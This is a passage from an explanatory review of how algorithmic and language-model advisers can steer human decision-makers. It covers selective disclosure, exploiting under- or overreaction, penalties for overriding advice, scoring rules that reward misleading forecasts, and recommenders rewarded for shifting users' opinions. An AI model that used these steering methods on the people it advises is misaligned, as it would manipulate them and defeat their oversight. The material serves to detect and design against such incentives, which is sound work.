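Whether a designer can gain from choosing what to reveal depends on the shape of the graph. If the graph never bends upwards, the designer does best to reveal nothing. If it never bends downwards, the designer does best to reveal everything. If it is a straight line, no scheme is better than any other. Suppose the loan manager sets the size of each loan in proportion to the applicant's chance of repaying, and the broker earns a fixed percentage of the amount lent. The broker's payoff is then a straight line, so he gains nothing by hiding 80 defaulters among the good applicants. He profited from the earlier scheme because the manager could only approve or refuse,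 which put a jump in the graph at a risk of 10 per cent.

### Which advisers can commit

Bayesian persuasion applies only if the designer fixes the reporting rule before the cases arrive, the decision-maker knows the rule, and the reports follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that choose a grading policy, agencies that choose a procedure for scoring hospitals, and companies that register drug trials in advance. A credit score with a fixed, published formula is a similar case. If the vendor can secretly update the tool, the manager cannot rely on any rule the vendor announces, and the advice is closer to cheap talk.

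| Adviser | Closest model | What the designer can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with a fixed, published formula | Bayesian persuasion | Steering through the choice of what to reveal |
| Tool that the vendor can change secretly | Cheap talk | Rough advice at best |
| Tool whose scores the manager never questions | Fixed decision rule | Any decision within the manager's limits |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the cheap-talk group because a model writes its advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. Little considers full commitment a strong assumption for most conversations between people but often a reasonable one for a durable institution. He notes that the results still hold if there is a small chance that the designer will break its promise. Repeated dealings can sometimes substitute for a promise, provided the decision-maker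 gets some feedback on past advice. For example, a manager who sees which of last year's loans went bad could punish a dishonest adviser by ignoring its later advice.

Commitment does not guarantee honesty. The bank that wants every decision to be 0.05 higher would bind itself to full disclosure if it could, because withholding facts increases its own losses as well as the manager's. The broker would instead bind himself to the misleading flag, because he wants approvals whatever the facts are, while the bank still wants decisions to follow the facts. A published formula is therefore useful, but a buyer would also need to know what the vendor gains from each decision.

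Commitment also removes a protection that the cheap-talk model seems to offer. Xu and Dean point out that the manager will ignore an adviser whose aims are too far from the manager's own. This limits the influence of a secretly hostile adviser, at least when the manager suspects the hostility. But by committing to an investigation, the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as the full truth would give him, even though he doesn't care about guilt at all.

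### Persuading people who misjudge evidence

The judge in the prosecutor example calculates every probability correctly, and real people often don't. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a decision-maker who moves only part of the way from her prior to the belief that the evidence supports. If she goes a share *α* of the way and acts at a threshold *q*, the evidence has to support a belief of

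*μ*₀ + (*q* − *μ*₀) / *α*.

Suppose the judge moves only halfway from her prior belief to the belief the evidence supports. To bring her from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor needs evidence that supports a belief of 0.7. He can get at most 43 convictions in 100 cases, 30 of guilty people and 13 of innocent ones. The judge is right in 87 cases instead of 70. Her stubbornness helps her because it forces the prosecutor to bring better evidence. If *α* is below about 0.29, however, even proof of guilt does not persuade her to convict, and she acquits everyone. Pan and colleagues show that persuasion never makes a decision-maker of this kind worse off than no persuasion.

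Their result does not cover people who overreact, but the formula extends easily to them. A judge who shifts her belief twice as far as she should would convict on evidence that supports only a 0.4 probability of guilt. The prosecutor could then get 75 convictions, 45 of them of innocent people. The judge would be right in just 55 cases and would do better to refuse to hear him. So whether it is safe to listen to an interested adviser depends on whether a person reacts too little or too much, and a manager who distrusts the software is in a better position than one who finds it more convincing than he should.

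A designer who doesn't know *α* can learn it from the person's yes-or-no decisions. Pan and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace that sends merchants fraud warnings and sees whether they ship the order. Their method starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps until the person stops complying. This order matters because evidence that is slightly too strong reduces the designer's payoff only a little, while evidence that is slightly too weak fails to persuade the person. Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with knowing *α* from the start grows in proportion to log log *T*, the slowest growth any method can achieve. That quantity rises from about 1.9 for a thousand decisions to 2.6 for a million.

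The person might notice this and act more sceptical than she is. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, consider such a person, although in their model the designer is trying to learn her prior belief. Their example is a platform that charges business users for the text a language model processes, and so always wants them to continue, even when it expects the request to fail. A user could sometimes stop when she would be better off continuing, hoping to get more reliable recommendations later. Li and Lin have the platform record her choice and wait before using it. If she values later benefits less than immediate ones, a long enough delay makes pretending not worthwhile unless she loses almost nothing by it, and then it hardly distorts what the platform learns. The platform's average loss per interaction shrinks towards zero. Pretending is therefore a weak defence unless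 the user is very patient.

Designers can also exploit underreaction by sending information in several steps. This gains them nothing with someone who reasons correctly, because one well-chosen signal can achieve as much as any series. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that the prosecutor always gains from a series of signals if the judge moves only part of the way to the correct belief each time. The result "innocent" should lower her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0, but a judge who goes halfway stops at 0.15. The prosecutor can then order another test, one that always detects guilt and wrongly implicates 3 per cent of innocent people. A positive result should raise her belief from 0.15 to 0.85. She again goes halfway, to 0.5, and convicts. The second test convicts about 2 more people, all of them innocent, in addition to the earlier 43, and the prosecutor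 can keep testing the rest.

Even an endless series would give him only limited power over this judge. But as Azrieli and Das report, other researchers have found that people who treat repeated or overlapping messages as independent evidence can be led to almost any belief. A loan manager who receives a score, a risk label and a written summary from the same model could make this error by counting them as three separate opinions.

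Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also examines persuasion in several steps. Azrieli and Das summarise its main finding as follows: a designer can never gain from splitting up information if the person ends up with the same belief however it is divided. A bank could test whether its managers meet this condition by giving some of them all the facts about a file at once and others the same facts one at a time.

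### Real managers fit neither model

An obvious objection is that nobody behaves like either of Xu and Dean's decision-makers. The first never notices that the bank is distorting his scores, even after years of surprising defaults. The second knows the bank's aims, its reporting rule and the spread of applicants' true chances, and can calculate the right response to every score. A busy manager probably knows none of these things precisely. Xu and Dean acknowledge that they do not explain how a decision-maker would detect manipulation.

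Little reviews how well such theories explain political campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. He considers the insights from commitment models mainly technical and not particularly well suited to most of what researchers observe in these areas. He still defends starting from the assumption that people reason correctly, because any model has to assume something about beliefs, people have good reason to get them right when the stakes are high, and small mistakes may not change the conclusions much. He would allow for other kinds of reasoning when there is evidence of a specific mistake, such as taking messages at face value.

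The defence is weaker for loan managers than for judges or politicians, because one file rarely matters much to the person who decides it. Mistakes can also be large. Suppose an adviser adds 0.05 to every score, as the language models tended to do, and the manager suspects it of adding only 0.02 and corrects for that. His decisions will be 0.03 too high in every case, which is three fifths of the shift the bank wanted.

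A manager's results can fall outside the range between the two models. A judge who underreacts to the prosecutor's evidence does better than one who reasons perfectly, and a judge who overreacts does worse than if she had ignored it. The exact figures in this section are therefore poor predictions for any particular manager. The mechanisms behind them seem more reliable, especially the finding that truthful, well-calibrated information can still serve the designer's aims at other people's expense.

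The race between the bank and a manager who learns slowly may be the most realistic part of Xu and Dean's account, because the outcome depends heavily on who adjusts faster. If the manager reconsiders once a year how he reads the scores, and the bank responds to any change in his behaviour within a week, he gets the decisions he wants for one week before the bank gets the ones it wants for the rest of the year.

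## When disagreeing with the recommendation becomes costly

In the last two sections, advice influenced people by changing what they believed. A recommendation can also change what happens to them if they turn out to be wrong. If the loan manager approves a loan against advice and the borrower defaults, he will have to explain his decision, which probably nobody would ask him to do if he had followed the advice.

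### A penalty for mistakes made against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess call preferences of this kind *recommendation-dependent*, because how bad a mistake is for the decision-maker depends on what the algorithm recommended. As explained earlier, a judge without advice should release anyone whose risk is at most *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the cost of a wrongful detention and *b* the cost of a wrongful release. Now add a personal cost *d*, which she bears only if the tool recommended detention, she released the defendant anyway, and it went wrong. It might be an audit, hostile headlines or a lost election. When the tool recommends detention, her cut-off falls to

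*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

Suppose wrongful detention carries a loss of 1 and wrongful release a loss of 3, so she normally releases defendants with a risk of up to 0.25. If *d* is 6, her cut-off after a recommendation to detain is 0.1. After considering all the evidence about one defendant, including the tool's recommendation to detain, she puts his risk at 0.15. Detaining him has an expected loss of 0.85, the chance that he would have caused no trouble. Releasing him has an expected loss of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 to the public but 0.15 × (3 + 6) = 1.35 to her, so she detains him. If she had made the same estimate without a recommendation, she would have released him.

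The recommendation may also have raised her estimate of his risk, as advice is meant to do. The penalty changes her decision after she has formed that estimate. The court trials described earlier measured the two effects together. To separate them, researchers could ask judges for their own risk estimates and check whether judges with the same estimate decide differently depending on the recommendation.

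A penalty for wrongly detaining someone the tool recommended releasing would raise her cut-off instead. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish this mistake less, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equally large gains, can produce the same behaviour without a penalty from a boss or a newspaper. Suppose the judge compares each outcome with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation, and minds doing worse three times as much as she values doing better. She then acts as if she faced a penalty of 6 for a wrongful release against advice and 2 for a wrongful detention against advice. Her cut-off is 0.10 when the tool recommends detention and 0.50 when it recommends release. For every defendant whose risk she puts between those figures,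 she does whatever the tool recommends. This effect would remain even if the court promised never to punish a judge for disagreeing.

Sometimes a decision-maker is penalized for every departure from the recommendation, even one that turns out well, for instance by having to write a justification. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a judge who is certain about a defendant ignores the penalty, because it applies only to departures that turn out to be wrong. But if the penalty applies to every departure and is greater than 1, she will follow a recommendation to detain even a defendant she knows to be harmless.

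A designer could take control of decisions by making disagreement burdensome. Suppose a bank wants its loan manager to approve applicants with a default risk of up to 25 per cent, but he minds a default nine times as much as a lost customer and approves only up to 10 per cent. If the bank requires paperwork whenever he refuses an applicant it recommended approving, and he minds the paperwork 1.5 times as much as a lost customer, his cut-off rises to (1 + 1.5) / 10, or 25 per cent. Every score he sees can be accurate, and he can keep his own view of defaults. This is less deceptive than a false score, since he can see the paperwork and complain about it. But applicants and the public still see a human decision that follows the bank's preferences instead of his.

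### When following advice too much does harm

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, the judge and the designer agree about everything except the penalty, so the penalty does harm by stopping the judge from acting on what she knows about the case. A recommendation that she interprets correctly can never make her decisions worse on average if there is no penalty, but with one, her decisions can be worse than if she had received no advice. The danger is greatest in uncertain cases, where she could easily be wrong whatever she decides and agreeing with the tool is safer for her.

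The model also assumes that she uses her own information well, which is doubtful for many real judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang find in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. A penalty that discouraged those overrides might improve decisions. But it would also discourage overrides by the other 10 per cent, so a court would do better to find out which judges override well than to penalise every override.

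### Giving the feared recommendation less often

McLaughlin and Spiess's first remedy is for the tool to make fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to overrule. In their example, the judge has one clue about a defendant and the tool has another. Each clue is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two add up to at least 1. Without a penalty, the tool should recommend detention when its clue is above 0.5. With a penalty, it should use a higher threshold and so recommend detention less often.

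Their second remedy is a "don't know" answer, which carries no penalty, for cases in the middle. The table applies both remedies to the judge from the earlier example, with costs of 1 and 3 and a penalty of 6 for a wrongful release against advice.

| Advice the judge receives | Average cost per case to the public |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| "Release" or "detain", no penalty | 0.188 |
| "Release" or "detain", with the penalty | 0.199 |
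| The same, with "detain" given less often | 0.198 |
| "Release", "don't know" or "detain", with the penalty | 0.130 |

Recommending detention less often hardly helps here. The best bar is about 0.53, so the tool recommends detention in 47 per cent of cases instead of 50. The third answer helps much more, but mainly because the judge learns more from three answers than from two. Without a penalty, it would have reduced the loss to 0.125. The penalty does fairly little harm in this example because the advice is so informative. It would do more harm to someone with weaker advice and better information of her own.

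### What silence costs

An exact risk score already gives the judge more information than any label. McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that adding an explicit recommendation can then only distort her decision. But she may read a recommendation into the score anyway, as a doctor might take a high risk of disease as an instruction to order a test. The designer can avoid this by withholding the score when it is close to the cut-off (*strategic silence*). Unlike the "don't know" answer, this reduces the information she gets.

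In another of their examples, a defendant's risk is the average of the judge's clue and the tool's. Both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, so the right cut-off for detention is 0.50. A wrongful release after a score above 0.50 carries an extra loss of 0.5 for the judge, which lowers her cut-off to 0.40. If her clue is 0.40 and the tool's is 0.55, the true risk is 0.475 and she should release the defendant. But the score is above 0.50, so her cut-off is 0.40 and she detains him. If the tool instead gives no score whenever its clue is near 0.50, she assumes the clue is 0.50, puts the risk at 0.45 and releases him.

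Withholding the score can also cause mistakes. If her clue is 0.52 and the tool's is 0.45, the true risk is 0.485. She would release this defendant if she saw the score, but without it she puts his risk at 0.51 and detains him. In cases like these two, withholding the score causes a mistake only when the true risk is within 2.5 percentage points of the cut-off, where the two decisions are almost equally good. The penalty, by contrast, leads her to detain people whose risk is as low as 0.40. Withholding scores close to the cut-off therefore does more good than harm, but the harm grows quickly if the tool also withholds scores further away.

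The remedy works only if people don't treat a missing score as a recommendation. If the withheld scores were mostly high, judges would learn to read a missing score as a warning. Also, the problem may not lie with middle scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of real caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middle scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Withholding middle scores from these caseworkers would do little harm, but it probably wouldn't change much either.

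### Cover for Kentucky's judges

The best evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own comes from Kentucky, where judges already had risk scores when the state added recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores.

In 2011, a court officer in Kentucky would phone a judge within a day of an arrest, describe the case and get a bail decision in a few minutes. A checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but did not give the score itself. On 8 June 2011, a state law took effect that recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation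 for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

In Albright's data, which cover about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law, relative to high-risk ones. The rate had been 31 per cent, so this was an increase of about half. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, which suggests that the recommendations did more than convey information.

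Like the Virginia study, Albright compared defendants on either side of a cut-off, here between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants who scored 14 were labelled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. The law therefore seems to have added 6.2 percentage points to a release rate of 16 per cent, an increase of about 40 per cent.

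The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 6.2-point increase may come from that change. Albright estimated that judges had previously used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, based on the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Even if the whole of the older 6.5-point gap came from judges' use of the risk level, using it in every case would have raised the gap to only about 8.1 points. Wider use could therefore explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The remaining 4.6 points are an increase of nearly 30 per cent. Albright's adjusted estimate for these marginal cases is 30 to 40 per cent. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reports 50 per cent for the same cases, a figure from an earlier version of Albright's paper.

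Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though the label could hardly have given judges any new information about them.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Cover reduces a judge's loss from mistakes that follow the advice, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty increases the loss from mistakes that go against it. If cover halved the loss from a wrongful release from 3 to 1.5, the judge in the earlier example would release defendants with a risk of up to 0.40 instead of 0.25. Albright mentions judges in New York City who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

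The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation came from a statute, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, which took some effort even if the reason was only a few words long. In an abstract of the paper on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright makes the broader claim that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions, which would cover both blame and effort.

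Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges without controlling them. After it took effect, they still demanded money bail from roughly half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. But the case shows how much a designer can decide by choosing the cutoff score for a recommendation. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14, which covered 90 per cent of defendants, because it wanted fewer people in jail. It could have used the same scores to push judges the other way by setting the cutoff at 2.

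### Scores that change what people care about

A score may affect people's priorities even when it comes without a recommendation and nobody will blame them for their decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this online with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated government decisions in two settings, one of them pretrial release. Such decisions involve several aims. A judge should consider the risk that a defendant will miss court, but also his freedom and the harm that jail does to him. A risk score quantifies only the risk.

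Green and Chen found that participants who saw risk scores gave risk more weight in their decisions. In the earlier example, if seeing a score makes a wrongful release seem four times as bad as a wrongful detention instead of three times, the cut-off falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and a defendant with a risk of 0.22 now goes to jail. A more accurate score would not prevent this, because the participants' priorities had changed as well as their predictions.

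The change made the simulated decisions harsher for Black defendants relative to white ones, because Black defendants were more likely to have high predicted risks. According to Government Technology, participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had changed. A court could therefore adopt a risk score to improve its predictions and end up with a stricter detention policy that nobody had chosen.

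The participants in the online experiment were members of the public, not judges, and experience may protect people from this effect. The Virginia judges who stayed lenient towards young defendants had an established legal principle to weigh against the score, which the participants lacked.

### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that staff had good reason to fear departing from a tool's predictions. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility, and the plan pays only while they meet Medicare's criteria. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and became part of the group in May 2020. It uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates, among other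 things, how long a patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients.

The most serious claims about the staff come from an investigation by the health news site STAT. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises its finding that, according to internal documents, managers set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. The patients and families who sued in 2023 allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the algorithm, whether or not patients needed more care. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* notes that the original complaint cites STAT for this, so the two accounts are not independent evidence.

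UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool makes decisions. In a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, the company says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether patients still need care, but the company says that the schedule depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement.

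This reply doesn't settle whether the coordinators were free to disagree with the prediction. At each review, a coordinator either extends the stay or refers the patient to a doctor who can end it. If her employer judges her by how close stays are to the projection, extending one beyond it counts against her even when she is sure the patient needs more time. She could refer the patient instead and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor might then decide honestly and independently, but on a case he would never have seen without the target. Whether this happened is unknown. It would help to know what share of referrals ended in denial, and whether coordinators referred more patients as the projected date approached.

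The staff records could show whether coordinators were penalized for disagreeing. In the February filing, UnitedHealth Group agreed to hand over criteria it used to evaluate staff but opposed a request for disciplinary records, citing employees' privacy and the work of searching thousands of files. It added that managers' notes are not part of those files, so a search might miss informal reprimands.

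The available filings and reports describe no court ruling on whether nH Predict determined denials or whether the company punished staff for departing from it. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions.

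In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce more documents, granting all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set new deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In the latest dispute, which is over damages, UnitedHealth asked in August to add the filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object that the deadline for such changes passed more than a year ago (*Plaintiffs'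 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

Even a final judgment might not establish how much influence the tool had. The contract claims depend on who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth could win by proving that a doctor made every denial. The coordinators might still have sent patients' cases to those doctors earlier than they thought right, to stay close to the number of days nH Predict had projected.

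## Checking whether the adviser is rewarded for steering

A bank can push its loan manager to follow the adviser by making him worse off if he disagrees. It can also unintentionally build an adviser that steers him. Developers usually choose a measure of success, called the *objective*, and adjust the software until it scores well. If steering raises the score, these adjustments make it more common in the adviser's reports. Anyone who buys or supervises an adviser should therefore find out what its objective is and whether changing people's decisions could improve its score.

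### What different objectives reward

Suppose the loan manager again acts on the square root of the odds in the report. An applicant has a 0.80 chance of repaying, and the adviser can report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. The best-scoring report depends on the objective.

| Objective | Best report | Chance the manager acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past files | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Acceptance: he acts on the report unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
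| Outcome: his terms fit the applicant's true chance | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Approval: he gives the adviser a high rating | Whatever he likes to see | Depends on his tastes |
| Owner's profit: a commission on the amount lent | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Past files are the safest test of accuracy because the adviser's reports can't change whether those borrowers repaid or defaulted. The adviser scores best by reporting 0.80, even though the manager, being cautious, then sets terms that are too harsh.

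Rewarding the adviser for acceptance can make its scores useless to the manager. This manager shades every score except 0.50, so the adviser would do best to report 0.50 for everybody. He would then accept every score and learn nothing. If the adviser recommends approval or refusal instead of giving a score, it can raise acceptance by recommending what he would have done anyway, or its owner can make its recommendations harder to reject.

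An outcome objective favours the kind of correction that Xu and Dean describe. In the table, it leads to the right decision only because it counts the right outcomes. If the bank counted only defaults, the adviser would do best by giving everyone a score of 0.01, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default.

Approval depends on the manager's tastes. If he gives high ratings to scores that confirm his first impression, training the adviser on his ratings will produce more such scores. If the adviser's owner earns a commission, the adviser does best by reporting 0.99 for everyone, at least until the manager stops believing the scores.

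Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating an expert who has a stake in the decision for what he loses when his forecast leads to a decision he dislikes. Suppose a mortgage broker forecasts whether house prices will fall, and the bank lends less if he expects a fall. If the bank makes up his lost commissions, he no longer minds what it decides, and a bonus for accuracy gives him a reason to be honest. But the bank has to know how much he stood to gain, and it pays him for loans it never makes. The method also assumes that the bank's decision doesn't affect the event he forecasts.

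An adviser may be optimised for more than the objective stated in its vendor's documents. For example, the vendor could train every version for accuracy, then test two versions on customers and keep the one whose recommendations customers accept more often. Over many updates, this selection favours acceptance just as training for it would.

### When accuracy rewards bad advice

Accuracy is a less innocent objective when the adviser's forecasts determine which outcomes anyone sees. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the actual result into a score. One common rule is squared error. If the forecast is *r*, the error is (1 − *r*)² when the event happens and *r*² when it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is *p* expects an error of

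*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

The expected error is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so the expert does best by reporting what he believes. A rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. Even an honest expert expects an error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for events that could go either way and close to zero for events that are nearly certain.

Suppose a borrower has fallen behind, and the bank can offer her repayment plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or plan B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The bank asks an expert to forecast both, chooses the plan with the better forecast, and scores him by squared error on that plan only. If he is honest, the bank chooses A and his expected error is 0.25. If he claims that A succeeds with probability 0.05 but is honest about B, the bank chooses B and his expected error is 0.09. He therefore expects a better score if he steers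 the bank to the plan that will probably fail.

The bank would have trouble noticing. His false forecast concerns plan A, which nobody tries, and his forecasts for plan B are perfectly calibrated.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with first noting this problem in 2010. Othman and Sandholm also proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can reliably make honest forecasting the adviser's best strategy.

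An expert can also gain by lying when neither option is especially predictable. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy and pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which he believes is the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

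Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An expert paid for accurate forecasts recommends an action that is certain to turn out badly over the best action if the best action's outcome is uncertain.

A lender's usual records can create the same incentive, because they show repayment only for people who got a loan. Suppose the manager takes scores at face value and approves applicants with at least a 0.75 chance of repaying. If the adviser correctly reports an applicant's chance as 0.80, she gets a loan and adds an expected error of 0.16. If it reports 0.70, the manager refuses her and she adds no error. A vendor that keeps adjusting its adviser to reduce the total error on loans made would therefore favour low scores for applicants who are likely but not certain to repay.

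Some uses of live data don't have this problem. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), it arises when the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action. A hospital, by contrast, may eventually learn whether a patient had a disease regardless of what the doctor ordered, and it can then score the advice against that fact.

### Paying for honesty

Chen and colleagues propose that the decision-maker give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide the expert's score by the chance of the action actually chosen. Suppose the bank uses the plan with the better forecast in 95 cases out of 100 and the other plan in 5. It divides the expert's error by 0.95 when it uses the first plan and by 0.05 when it uses the second, so an error on the rarely used plan counts 20 times over. On average, this is the same as scoring him on both plans in every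 case. If he is honest, his expected error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If he claims that A succeeds with probability 0.05, his expected error on A rises to about 0.45 and the total to 0.54, so lying no longer improves his score.

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know which questions he tends to pick, they will neglect the others. But if he might pick any question, and gives more weight to the ones he picks less often, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

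The drawback is that some people get the worse option. Five borrowers in 100 are offered plan B although the bank expects it to fail, and two fewer plans succeed as a result. Chen and colleagues show that the bank can make these cases as rare as it likes, but the rarer they are, the more the expert's score depends on a handful of them. If the bank offered the rarely used plan in 1 case in 1,000, each error on that plan would count 1,000 times. A judge could hardly release or detain defendants at random to keep a forecaster honest, but a lender might accept some random decisions, since a few loans to low-scoring applicants would also show how people it normally refuses would have repaid.

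Alternatively, the bank can avoid making random choices by giving the expert a share in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the decision-maker follows the recommendation, and they prove that every scoring rule that gives the expert no reason to lie amounts to giving or selling him shares in her project. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the borrower's plan succeeds, and the expert can buy a fraction *r* of it for *r*²/2. The price of each extra bit rises as he buys more, so he stops when it reaches what he thinks that bit is worth. If he thinks A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance, he would buy half a share after recommending A, for an expected profit of 0.125, or a tenth of a share after recommending B, for an expected profit of 0.005. He therefore recommends A, and the size of his purchase reveals the chance he gives it.

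This costs the bank part of its gains and limits what it can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. The expert would have no reason to say truthfully whether a plan reliably brings in £100 or is a gamble between £200 and nothing. If the bank paid him extra for getting that right, he would again have a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict.

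The assumption that the decision-maker follows the recommendation matters a great deal for an adviser to a real manager. If he discounts high scores, an adviser with a fixed share in the results does best to exaggerate them, just as the outcome objective did in the table. A share rewards good results, and good results require honesty only if people respond sensibly to honest advice. (*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that two experts who compete for a fixed total reward can also overcome Othman and Sandholm's result.)

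All of this is theory about a rational expert who knows how he will be scored. It shows what a reward favours, but a particular adviser may not have learned to exploit that reward.

### Tracing the reward on a diagram

A real objective may be too complicated for this kind of arithmetic. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to find where an incentive could arise. Such a diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its reward and other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

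One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The diagram has three main nodes, for the posts, the user's opinion and the clicks. An arrow runs from the posts straight to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. A second runs from the posts to the user's opinion, because reading changes people's views, and a third runs from the opinion to the clicks, because those views affect what people click on. The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user. But because of the path through the user's opinion, the system could earn more reward by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

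Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when a system can affect its reward through some variable, here the user's opinion. To isolate that route, they ask how often a user would click on the usual posts if she held the opinion that different posts would have given her. Suppose she clicks on 10 of 100 ordinary posts, but would click on 14 of the same 100 after a month of angry political posts. The 4 extra clicks come entirely from the change in her opinion, so they are the system's gain from changing it.

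For the loan adviser, a buyer can draw a similar diagram and look for a route from the score through the manager to the reward. If the vendor trains the adviser on past files, the reward depends on the score and the recorded repayment, so no route passes through the manager. If the bank rewards acceptance, there is an obvious route, because the score affects the manager's decision and that decision sets the reward. Rewarding accuracy on live loans also creates a route, but it is easier to miss. The score affects whether the manager approves a loan, and only approved loans can have repayments to compare with the score.

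*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates that a system has no incentive to control a variable that does not influence its reward. The platform could, for instance, remove the incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding posts for the clicks they would probably get from someone with her original opinions. The posts might still change her opinions by accident, but that would not increase the system's reward.

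The method depends on an accurate diagram. A buyer who forgets that approval determines which outcomes the vendor records will find no route and conclude that the adviser is safe. The arrows show only that an incentive is possible. Estimating its size requires data like the clicks in the example. A poorly trained system might also never discover the incentive.

### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It is the largest American provider of such software for ordinary apartment buildings, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with RealPage. The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025.

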